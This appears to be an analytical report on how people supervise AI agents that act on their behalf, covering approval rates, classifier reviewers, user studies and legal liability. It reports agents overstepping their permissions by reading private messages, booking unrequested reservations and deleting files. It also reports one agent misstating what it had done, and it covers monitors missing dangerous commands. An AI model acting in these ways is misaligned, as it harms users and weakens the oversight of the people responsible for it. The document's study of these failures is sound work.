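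The first row is probably the most relevant to a user's own agent. Daniel is more likely to lose a booking because his agent was overeager than because a hotel attacked it. By comparison, the classifier in Anthropic's Claude Code missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone too far. OpenAI's reviewer isn't necessarily better, because real cases can be harder to recognize than invented ones and the companies may define going too far differently. Both results suggest that a model checking another model will miss a noticeable minority of overreaching actions.

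The Codex figures may also not apply to Dots. About 93% of the coding actions in the illustration stayed inside the sandbox, where a mistake could affect only local files. A representative is meant to write to people, change bookings and spend money, so a much larger share of its important actions would need review. The reviewer would also face questions that are less technical, such as whether a reply commits Carol to a deadline.

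### The complaint about Muse

The complaint about Muse concerns reading, which many permission systems treat as safer than other actions. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reports that Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., had been exchanging messages about new iPhones with his podcast co-host, Stephen Robles. Moments later, Muse sent Aten a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to do the research. It also pointed out a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday.

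Aten says he hadn't asked for this and had never given Muse permission to read his messages. He remembers explicitly declining access. According to TechRadar, Muse gave him a false account of what it had done when he questioned it.

Aten may have declined access on one screen and allowed it on another without realizing that the second choice also covered messages, or he may have set everything correctly and the software didn't follow his settings. His memory of setting up the app can't establish which happened, but a record of when each setting changed and which app or screen changed it could settle much of the question.

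Muse's explanation wouldn't settle the question either, because a model asked why it had access to something may give a plausible answer without checking the settings. When users ask an agent about its permissions, the harness rather than the model should look up the current settings and display them.

Aten found out only because Muse made a suggestion based on what it had read. An agent that reads messages without acting on them gives its user much less reason to suspect anything. A payment appears on a card statement and an email appears in the sent folder, but reading usually leaves no trace that an ordinary user would notice. An action log should therefore record which messages an agent opened, even when it changed nothing.

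The complaint is one person's experience, so it can't show how often Muse reads messages against a user's wishes, but it does show why having an agent ask before making changes isn't always enough. ChatGPT's "Allow read actions" setting would permit such reading in a connected messaging app, and a user who objected would need to choose "Always ask" or not connect the app. Robles and the editor had no such choice, because their messages reached Muse through Aten's account regardless of the settings on their own phones.

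## Whether people use the controls

A control protects Daniel only if he wants it, sets it up, uses it in time and notices the problem when he uses it. Researchers usually study one of these steps, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next. Daniel could ask for approval requests, turn them on, answer every one and still approve the wrong payment. Shi and DiFranzo point out that product documentation can show that a control exists, but not that people understand or use it.

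Most of the evidence comes from programmers and their coding agents. Programmers adopted agents early, and their tools keep detailed records.

### What people say they want

People who try agents generally want to keep the important decisions for themselves. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), participants supervised an agent as it used websites. They were glad to let it search for information and fill in forms, but they wanted to make financial decisions themselves and to be consulted when several options were reasonable. One participant suggested that the agent show its top three choices and wait.

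People can only ask for limits on behavior they know about. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026, *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*) had 22 adults chat for a month with "Day", an AI companion that had a hidden goal for each conversation. In later interviews, they showed participants Day's strategies and the profile it had built of them. This empowered some participants and left others disenchanted. Yun and colleagues recommend that a chatbot show how much initiative it is taking, what it remembers and what its limits are, and let people adjust all three during the chat. Day didn't act for anyone, so the study is only weak evidence of what users would want from an agent that does.

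People form some preferences only while the agent is working. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants often didn't mention a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent going against it. They could hardly have set a boundary for that preference beforehand, and if they had been away from the screen, they would have missed the chance to correct the agent.

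### What people set up

When people have to set limits in advance, many put off the decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Before the day began, 35 of them set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 of them chose it for all four.

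Choosing "Ask" is reasonable for someone who can't foresee every case, but the protection then depends on how carefully they answer each request.

The best figures on the settings people actually use come from Claude Code. In its August 2026 post on making auto mode the default, Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Of these rules, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run any script, which is nearly as broad. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the permission checks off.

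Many users change their settings, often to reduce checking. The figures cover only permissive choices, so they don't show how many people tightened their limits. Claude Code also began by asking about nearly everything, so users had much more room to loosen its limits than to tighten them.

Loosening the settings can expose users to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on auto-approve, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request gave too little information to help, and some reports involved both problems. All of the reports describe harm, so they can't show how often people use auto-approve without trouble.

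### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest study of how people supervise an agent in ordinary use. It draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other companies' products built on Claude. Claude classified the sessions because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and typically lasts about 45 seconds.

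The agent also stopped itself to ask for clarification, and did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reasons for stopping were quite different from people's most common reasons for interrupting it.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
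| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request a password or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the first reason for interrupting clearly involves errors, and even that includes cases where the user had left something out. A person who stops the agent because it is slow hasn't caught a mistake, so people must catch errors less often than they interrupt. The agent's own questions have a similar weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

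### Whether experienced users supervise better

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps with a better sense of when they need to. This is plausible, and it would be good news for users of representatives, who can't approve every sentence. But several other explanations fit the same numbers.

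One possible reason experienced users interrupt more often is that people who turn off approval requests can object only by interrupting. Suppose a new user and an experienced user each object to nine turns in 100. The new user refuses an approval request in four of those turns and interrupts the other five. The experienced user gets no requests and interrupts all nine. If Anthropic counts only interruptions, the rate is 5% for the new user and 9% for the experienced user, although both objected equally often.

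Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. It notes too that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the shift could come from people gradually changing a setting they never wanted.

A third possibility is that the users who stay differ from those who quit. If half of all new users interrupt in 1% of turns and the other half in 9%, the average is 5%. If the first half then leave, the average rises to 9%, though nobody has changed their behavior. The auto-approve figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged at least about five a day, so they are an unusual group.

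The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the change less favorably, stressing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but about 91% of turns still went uninterrupted. Whether that was enough interruption depends on how often the agent was going wrong.

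According to Anthropic's internal figures, staff interventions in Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have become less attentive, but they also had less to correct. A study could separate these explanations by following the same people over time on similar tasks, counting refusals as well as interruptions, and checking whether the turns they stopped were going wrong.

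It is also unclear how far these findings apply to an agent that speaks for someone. Anthropic warns that software work is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. In its sample of activity from other companies' products, nearly half of the agents' actions were in software engineering, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Its example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, which an agent that speaks for someone would do routinely.

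### What a 93% approval rate can show

People often cite a 93% approval rate as proof that users don't read approval requests. The figure comes from Anthropic's March 2026 post about how it built auto mode, where the company uses it to explain why it wanted an alternative to manual approval. The August post gives a newer figure of 97%.

Neither figure can measure vigilance alone. Suppose that two of 100 requests are harmful and the user refuses seven. If the refusals fall at random, each request has a 7% chance of being refused, so the expected number of harmful requests caught is

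2 × 7/100 = 0.14.

This user would catch about one harmful request in every 14. But another user could refuse both harmful requests and five harmless ones, and also approve 93%. A perfect supervisor would refuse only the two harmful requests and approve 98%. Careful users whose agents rarely ask for anything dangerous would probably have high approval rates, as would careless users.

Other evidence suggests that some approvals are careless. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approves requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Another felt that following the agent too closely would defeat the purpose of having one. The interviewees generally paid less attention as their confidence in the agent grew.

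Claude Code users also reject Claude's plans far more often than its requests for individual permissions (39% versus 3%, according to Anthropic). This shows that people don't accept whatever the agent proposes, though they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because they found an error. A plan describes what will happen in terms of the user's goal, whereas a permission request may show only a line of code. Daniel would probably give more thought to "Cancel the old booking, then look for a new room" than to a series of separate requests to contact the hotel. He would still need limits on the individual steps, since an agent can stray from a plan he has approved.

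### How many bad requests people refuse

To measure vigilance, researchers have to know which requests are harmful, and the easiest way to know is to plant harmful ones. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

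The testers refused the dangerous commands in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

If the testers refused ordinary requests about as rarely as other users do, random refusals would have caught only around 3%. So they were probably paying some attention, but much less than a safeguard requires. They may also have been less careful than usual, since they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. And Anthropic published the result in a post promoting the product that did better. Still, more careful users would have to catch several times as many of these commands to match the classifier.

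Yan's experiment is closer to what Daniel's agent does. The simulated agent took 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond anything the user had asked for. Each approval request described the action in plain language, with the amount or recipient where there was one. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let eight of the required actions through and referred the rest to the user. The third group had set its own rules.

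The table shows how often people approved each unrequested action when asked.

| Unrequested action | Asked about every action | Model checked first | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
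| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, compared with 53.9% in the group with a model and 39.6% in the group with rules. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the gap between the people asked about every action and the rules group was still statistically significant, but the gap between the model and rules groups was not.

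The people with rules did worse mainly because they approved unrequested actions when asked. Of the 148 they let through, they had personally approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Some of the strictest people had chosen "never" and so weren't asked, which would raise the approval rates in the last column. But their overall blocking rate includes everything the "never" rules stopped, and it was still the lowest of the three.

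Yan doesn't establish why. People who had set a rule may have felt that any action they were asked to approve had already passed a check, although "ask" meant that nothing had checked it. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan recruited some of the rule-setters separately, after random assignment had ended. People also sometimes want an action they didn't request. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, and some may have been glad of it. People who were asked about every action blocked 68% of the other unrequested actions.

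Guo and colleagues' study of sensitive messages left open whether people do better with approval requests than with general rules. Yan's results suggest that they do, at least when the rules are mostly set to "ask". Participants set too few firm rules to show that such rules fail, and a "never" rule did block every action it covered.

The participants felt highly in control under all three designs, and their ratings didn't differ reliably. Setting rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. Counting setup time, it didn't reliably save time over an 18-action day, though it might over a month.

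These people refused far more than Anthropic's testers did. They read plain descriptions instead of commands, and seven of the 18 actions they saw called for refusal, compared with one in a whole session for Anthropic's testers. In real use, the better products probably have plain wording like Yan's, but actions that call for refusal are probably as rare in almost all products as they were in Anthropic's test. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows how little a command can reveal. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

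Automatic review can reduce the number of requests people see, which may reduce fatigue, but seeing fewer requests didn't make people more careful in Yan's experiment. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports in *Auto review* that about 7% of chats in that mode interrupt the user at all. In Yan's experiment, the group with a model saw 10 requests instead of 18 and still approved nearly half of the seven that were for unrequested actions. Fatigue may matter more after the dozens of requests that wore down Anthropic's testers.

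### Checking work that looks finished

Many users skip the individual steps and check the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in a study of 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions. Two were correct, two had errors that made the supplied tests fail, and two had errors that the tests missed. The instructions warned that passing the tests didn't guarantee a correct program.

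One task was to work out what a customer owed after charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. To find the error, the participant had to test a case such as a charge followed by an equal refund, and notice that the balance wasn't zero. Neither the supplied example nor a test with a canceled charge would reveal it.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors, or 39%. The table shows where the others got past them.

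| Stage reached | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something that the task's requirements made risky | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 35 |
| Recognized the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed an error less directly. The biggest drop was between the first two rows. Participants did check, but often by rerunning an example or asking the agent to review its own work. In five cases, the evidence of the error was on the screen and the participant misread it.

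Most people who missed an error did not realize it. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A user's confidence is therefore a poor sign that a check has worked, and a provider that surveys users about how well they supervise their agents could get very misleading answers.

Participants in the study who often delegated work to agents found no more of the errors than those who didn't, but skill in Python did help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Knowledge of the work seems to matter more than experience with agents. Carol is well placed to notice that her stand-in has misstated her view, but Daniel may not know enough about hotel rates to spot a bad one.

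Feedback may help too. After three tasks, participants saw how well they had done. They fixed 28% of the hidden errors before this feedback and 51% afterward. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the improvement could have come from practice with the tasks.

People also seemed to pay closer attention after an obvious failure, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second figure comes from only six people. If the result holds up, users would have little reason to stay alert when their representative is usually right.

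The 39% depends heavily on the errors chosen, since the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The exercises were also short, and some participants tried less hard because nothing depended on the result.

### Watching an agent use websites

Tang and colleagues studied how people supervise an agent while it is still working. They built websites with 16 kinds of dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as pre-ticked boxes or fees that appear late. People used some of the sites on their own and supervised an agent on others. When supervising, they saw the agent's plan beside its actions on a split screen and could take over at any time.

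In 14 of the 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the trick when supervising than when working alone. But they also noticed fewer tricks. They answered no 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone, when asked whether they had seen anything manipulative.

These results are consistent because participants often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided some traps they never saw. This supports a stop control that doesn't require a reason, since a vague suspicion was often enough to make people stop. The drawback is that the task is left unfinished.

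Supervisors missed things because they watched the agent instead of the page. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight said they switched between the agent's plan and its actions and often missed something in one or the other. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

Participants were more attentive when the agent asked them a direct question. For instance, they almost always checked its work before confirming an order. They may have taken more care than Claude Code users, who approve requests quickly, because they saw only a few requests and understood what each one was about. They were also in a laboratory with a researcher nearby, using mock websites and agents that newer products have since replaced. Tang and colleagues conclude that a confirmation should show what the agent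 looked at and which options it considered. For Daniel, that would mean seeing the hotel's other rates next to the one the agent proposes to accept.

### Supervising a stand-in while doing something else

A stand-in is meant to free its user for other things, but supervising it reduces that freedom. Cheng, Shirado and Kasahara (2025) measured this effect in *Conversational Agents on Your Behalf*. Eighteen pairs of people held voice calls about fictional student applications. One person in each pair, the user, asked questions about a student while secretly doing as much arithmetic as possible. The other person answered and didn't know about the arithmetic or the agent.

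Each pair had three five-minute conversations. In one, the user spoke without an agent. In another, an agent spoke in the user's place, and the user could neither hear the call nor step in. In the third, the agent spoke when the user didn't, and the user could listen, read a live transcript and take over by talking. The agent could only play recordings of the user's own voice from an earlier practice conversation, and a language model picked the one that fitted best.

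Users solved the most problems when the agent handled the whole call. They solved 33% fewer when they did all the talking and 36% fewer when they shared the call with the agent. Being able to supervise the agent therefore removed the benefit of using it, even though the agent still spoke about 40% of the words on the user's side. Thirteen of the 18 users said that sharing took more effort, and 11 felt they had to follow the conversation closely. Many worried about whether the agent would represent them accurately.

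Despite all that monitoring, users rarely intervened. The agent gave an average of three responses in a shared conversation, and users overrode it an average of 0.5 times, or about once for every six responses. We can't tell from this whether users caught the agent's mistakes, because Cheng and colleagues didn't count the mistakes. Users may have judged most of the responses good enough, or they may have been busy with arithmetic.

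However, nine users were uncomfortable when they couldn't take part, and one compared it to being "in the dark". Users also rated those conversations lower than the others, but their partners didn't. Only three of the 18 partners suspected any automation, and two of those three already knew about the team's research.

One partner kept referring to a student as "they", but the agent kept saying "he". The partner didn't know that software was speaking and would naturally have blamed the user, who couldn't hear the mistake. When the agent repeated a question, some other partners assumed they had been unclear and explained again. Carol therefore can't count on Alice and Bob to tell her when her stand-in makes a mistake, especially if they don't know they are talking to one.

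The task was artificial, and asking standard questions is easier for an agent than defending someone's share of a laboratory. A more reliable agent might also have let users relax. But nine users felt the need to monitor the agent even when it was responding well, so better performance alone may not be enough. For a routine call, it may make more sense to limit the agent to a few safe topics and check the transcript afterward than to supervise it live, though this works only if the user reads the transcript.

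### Reading logs and using safe words

No published study appears to report how often users open their agent's log, how much of it they read or how many mistakes they find there. The closest research involves people who had already agreed to look. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) examines how people find and define errors in the work of computer-using agents. In Bai and colleagues' second study, most viewers left comments on the recorded meeting, but they had come to the laboratory to watch it. Neither study tests whether someone like Carol would read a transcript on a busy morning.

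Interviews suggest that many people would check the log only after something had gone wrong. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One checked little of what the agent did as long as the result worked. Another watched YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. A third started checking more carefully after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. These are only a few people talking about AI in general. But if an agent makes a false statement to a hotel clerk, no error message appears, so nothing would prompt a user with the same habits to open the log.

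No study appears to have measured whether people use a safe word with an agent that represents them. The test with the fantasy villain used a simulated player, and Bai and colleagues proposed safe words but did not build one. The published cases of failed stop commands, such as Summer Yue's, come from people who tried to stop an agent, so they leave out anyone who forgot the command, hesitated to interrupt a meeting or never noticed the problem.

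The closest measurement of safe-word use comes from the override in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. The software cut off the agent as soon as the user spoke, and users didn't need a special word or a reason. But most of the time they were steering the conversation rather than stopping it, and the agent could speak again once they fell silent. Interruptions in Claude Code differ even more from a safe word, since people often interrupt because it is slow or they have what they need.

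Disclosure has a similar gap between wanting a control and using it, because people who want to know about others' agents often don't disclose their own. Providers could supply much of the missing evidence on the other controls. Anthropic's study shows that a company can count interruptions across a whole product without its staff reading the conversations. The makers of personal agents could count log views, pauses and rule changes in the same way. To learn whether those actions catch mistakes, they would also need to plant harmless errors, such as a wrong date in a draft that the agent will never send, and see how many users correct them.

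## Who is responsible when a control goes unused

If few people set firm limits, read logs or stop an agent in time, someone still has to bear the loss when it does the wrong thing. Suppose Daniel's agent books a nonrefundable room for the wrong week. The argument for making him pay goes like this:

1. Daniel had the means to limit the agent, watch it and stop it.
2. Someone who has those means and chooses to delegate answers for the result.
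3. So Daniel answers for the booking.

The argument is easiest to accept when a user has deliberately given up a control, as the photographer did when he turned on Turbo mode. Even he agreed only to let commands run without his approval, not to lose a drive. Holding users responsible also gives them a reason to be careful, since someone who never bore the losses from an agent's mistakes would have little reason to set a spending cap.

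### Where the premises fail

Suppose the agent can ask before each payment, but the provider ships it with that setting off and Daniel never finds it. The first premise is true only in the sense that the setting existed. The second is false because it depends on Daniel having made a choice, and the provider made this one. If the agent had explained the setting in plain words during setup and Daniel had declined it, he would be much more responsible.

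Some users state a limit and lose money anyway. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, cites a Forbes report about Jason Yeh, an investor who asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee. Yeh had limited the agent in the most natural way, by asking it only to look. According to Fortune, this can happen when a shop accepts an access token the user approved weeks earlier, even though today's instruction is only to search. A user could easily think that the instruction had changed the permission.

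The first premise is weaker when the harm is over before anyone can react, as in the nine-second database deletion. Only a limit set beforehand would have helped, and a developer who thought the access token covered only domain names would have believed such a limit was already in place. It seems fair to hold users responsible for not setting limits they could have understood and set, and the company that issued the token responsible for the limits it left out.

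The third case involves a counterpart who never agreed to deal with an agent. Suppose Daniel wants one room, but his agent reserves four at a small hotel, which then turns other guests away. The hotel had none of the controls. Daniel brought the agent into the exchange and stood to gain from it, so he should answer to the hotel even if he could not have prevented the mistake. The conclusion holds in this case even if both premises are false.

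The argument therefore fails to separate who compensates the counterpart from who ultimately bears the loss. Daniel can owe the hotel for the rooms and still have a good claim against the provider, much as a shop refunds a customer for a faulty kettle and then claims the money back from the manufacturer.

Some counterparts can protect themselves by refusing to deal with agents. According to Vogel, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive said the bank would not let in unvetted outside agents, and Schwab's chief executive said the firm was blocking unauthorized ones. A small hotel probably can't do this. It may not even know it is dealing with an agent, because an agent that signs in with its user's credentials looks like the user, as *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) points out. The paper proposes that agents carry short-lived credentials that show who the user is, which company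 controls the agent and what the agent may do. The hotel could then refuse a request for four rooms if Daniel had authorized only one.

### Contracts made by an "electronic agent"

American law already has an answer to the first question where the agent has made a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond without a person reviewing it. Under UETA, two such agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or read the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

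So Daniel can't escape the four-room booking just by proving that he never saw it. He could argue that the action wasn't attributable to him, for example because a thief had taken over the agent. Ordinary rules about mistake still apply, so a hotel that knew the agent had misunderstood might be unable to enforce the booking.

UETA's official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool and generally hold its user responsible for the results. But the drafters had in mind programs that followed preset instructions. They foresaw that AI might one day act autonomously and left courts room to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

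UETA also has a narrow rule for errors. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can avoid the mistake's effect if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must report the error promptly after learning of it, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it. Daniel could use this rule if he typed "11 nights" instead of "1" on a hotel's automated booking page that had no confirmation screen.

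If his own agent entered the 11, the rule as written probably wouldn't help him, because it covers errors that the individual makes. But it could help the other party. Suppose a private seller offers Daniel's agent a bicycle for $20, meaning $200, and the agent accepts at once. The seller may be able to avoid the sale if the agent gave no chance to correct the price. The parties can't waive this protection by contract, so a provider has good reason to make its agent confirm the terms with the other side before committing.

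### Who pays in the end

These rules can bind Daniel to the hotel, but whether the provider should reimburse him depends on the provider's terms, consumer law and whether the provider was at fault. EqualAI, the nonprofit that Vogel runs, had executives work through a crisis at an imaginary company. The company's contracts with its suppliers didn't cover who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake, and its records weren't detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent had done. A user who couldn't prove what happened would have a similar problem in a claim against the provider.

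Vogel notes that California now bars companies from avoiding civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The statute covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so Daniel can't use that defense against the hotel either. Defendants can still raise other defenses, including that someone else was partly at fault. A court would still have to divide the blame between a user who left a control off and a provider who made it hard to find.

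Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed extending the federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage. The change might cover a company that ignored repeated reports that its agent was deleting files, but probably not one whose agent misread a date.

### Logging and oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs and human oversight only for high-risk systems. The table summarizes the main duties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* and the European Commission's *Article 14* and *Article 26*.

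| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can automatically record events throughout its lifetime, to help identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure |
| 26 | Deployer | Competent people assigned to oversee the system, monitoring of its operation, and logs kept for at least six months where the deployer controls them |

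Article 14 requires the stop procedure to halt the system "in a safe state". An agent that stopped after canceling Daniel's old booking but before making the new one might not meet that standard. The article also says that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A warning would be a weak way to meet this requirement, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were warned and still missed most of the hidden errors.

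None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that start to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Most systems already on the market when the duties start will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterward. The same regulation gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to mark synthetic content.

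It is less clear whether personal agents will be covered. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act has no separate category for agents. They typically count as AI systems, so the transparency rules and the ban on harmful manipulation can apply to them, but logging and oversight duties apply only to agents classified as high-risk. The document describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary.

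Moving a hotel booking isn't a high-risk use, which suggests that Daniel's agent falls outside Articles 12 and 14. But under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly when those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. A personal agent marketed as able to handle any task could therefore count as high-risk, even if Daniel only uses it for travel. The guidelines were a draft for consultation and wouldn't bind a court.

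Daniel would have no duties as a deployer because the Act exempts personal use. A marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows that this exemption survived the 2026 changes. According to the European Commission's *Recital 13*, using a system may affect people other than the deployer, but the exemption still applies when it does. The provider's duties don't depend on who the user is, so the provider of a high-risk agent would have to build the log and the stop control even for Daniel. These articles wouldn't require him to open the log or watch the agent.

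If Carol's agent were high-risk, her employer would also have to assign competent overseers, keep the logs and tell affected workers about the system. If the employer used a general agent that wasn't high-risk to screen job applicants, it could also take on the provider's duties, because it would have changed the system's intended purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the company that trained the underlying model may be a third party with separate obligations.

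American regulators have less specific rules to work with. Genasci Smith and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that it remained unclear which agent practices the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would treat as unfair. The FTC has acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, such as DoNotPay, which advertised an AI lawyer. Its endorsement guidelines also call for disclosure of material commercial connections. In theory, these guidelines should apply to an agent that recommends a hotel in return for a fee, but the FTC may not enforce them that way.

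### Keeping the user in control

Because the law leaves so much open, people mainly disagree about who should have to prevent the harm. Some argue that users must stay in control because only they know what they want. Guo and colleagues' study of sensitive messages supports this, since two people judging the same message from the same position often disagreed about whether it was acceptable. A provider that decided for everyone would get many of those cases wrong. Daniel may also prefer a cheap room by a noisy road, and nobody should overrule him.

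But users who know what they want may still not notice when an agent does something else. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their requests, though hardly any of them can have wanted those commands to run. The case for user control is therefore a much stronger reason to let users set the goals and limits than to make them catch every time an agent departs from them.

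Vogel wants permission rules in place before agents act. An assistant would get only the access its task requires, so permission to read an inbox wouldn't include permission to send email. Safeguards that users know about would apply before it spent money, shared sensitive data or changed who could access an account. Independent testers would continually check that assistants respect their limits and disconnect when a user revokes access. She cites a tester of Instinct who received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting it.

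Narrow permissions would limit the damage from an inattentive user, but somebody has to choose them, and in Yan's experiment the people who set their own rules ended up less protected than those who set none. Another of Vogel's proposals avoids this problem by having companies decide before release who investigates an unauthorized action, who can halt the assistant and how users get their money back. Yeh could then have recovered his $200 without proving that he had supervised the assistant properly.

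### Automatic checks by the provider

A second position is that the provider is responsible for checks that work even when no one is paying attention. The best evidence for this is that Anthropic's classifier caught far more of the planted commands than the testers did. A provider can also improve a check for all its users at once, whereas training millions of users to read requests more carefully would be slow, and the effect might not last.

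These checks still miss some harmful actions, and they can't tell what a particular user wants. One traveler may welcome a $25 lounge pass that another would consider an unauthorized purchase. A check also reflects the interests of the company that writes it. If a provider earned a commission from a hotel chain, its reviewer might approve a harmless-looking booking there that cost Daniel $40 more than a better room across the street.

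### A duty of loyalty

The possibility of such steering is the main reason for a third position, which would make providers fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a financial adviser, has a legal duty to put the client's interests first. Genasci Smith and colleagues, who work at or recently graduated from Stanford, want this duty to fall on both the company that trained the model and the company that offers the agent. It would have four parts:

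- The companies would disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
- They would not let the agent steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- They would use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else.
- They would get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, but not before every action.

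They argue that disclosure alone would do too little because users may never see the options an agent rejected. Their example is Amazon's shopping agent, which can recommend and buy products. Users don't learn how it weighs Amazon's profits or advertising relationships against their own interests.

Existing law on agents probably doesn't impose this duty. It treats software as an instrument of the person using it, so the software can't be an agent in the legal sense. The company probably isn't one either, because that would require the user to directly control its actions. This is hard to reconcile with the argument for making Daniel pay, which assumes that he has enough control to be responsible for the result. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want Congress to create the duty, starting with healthcare and finance, and only for tasks that a user has delegated.

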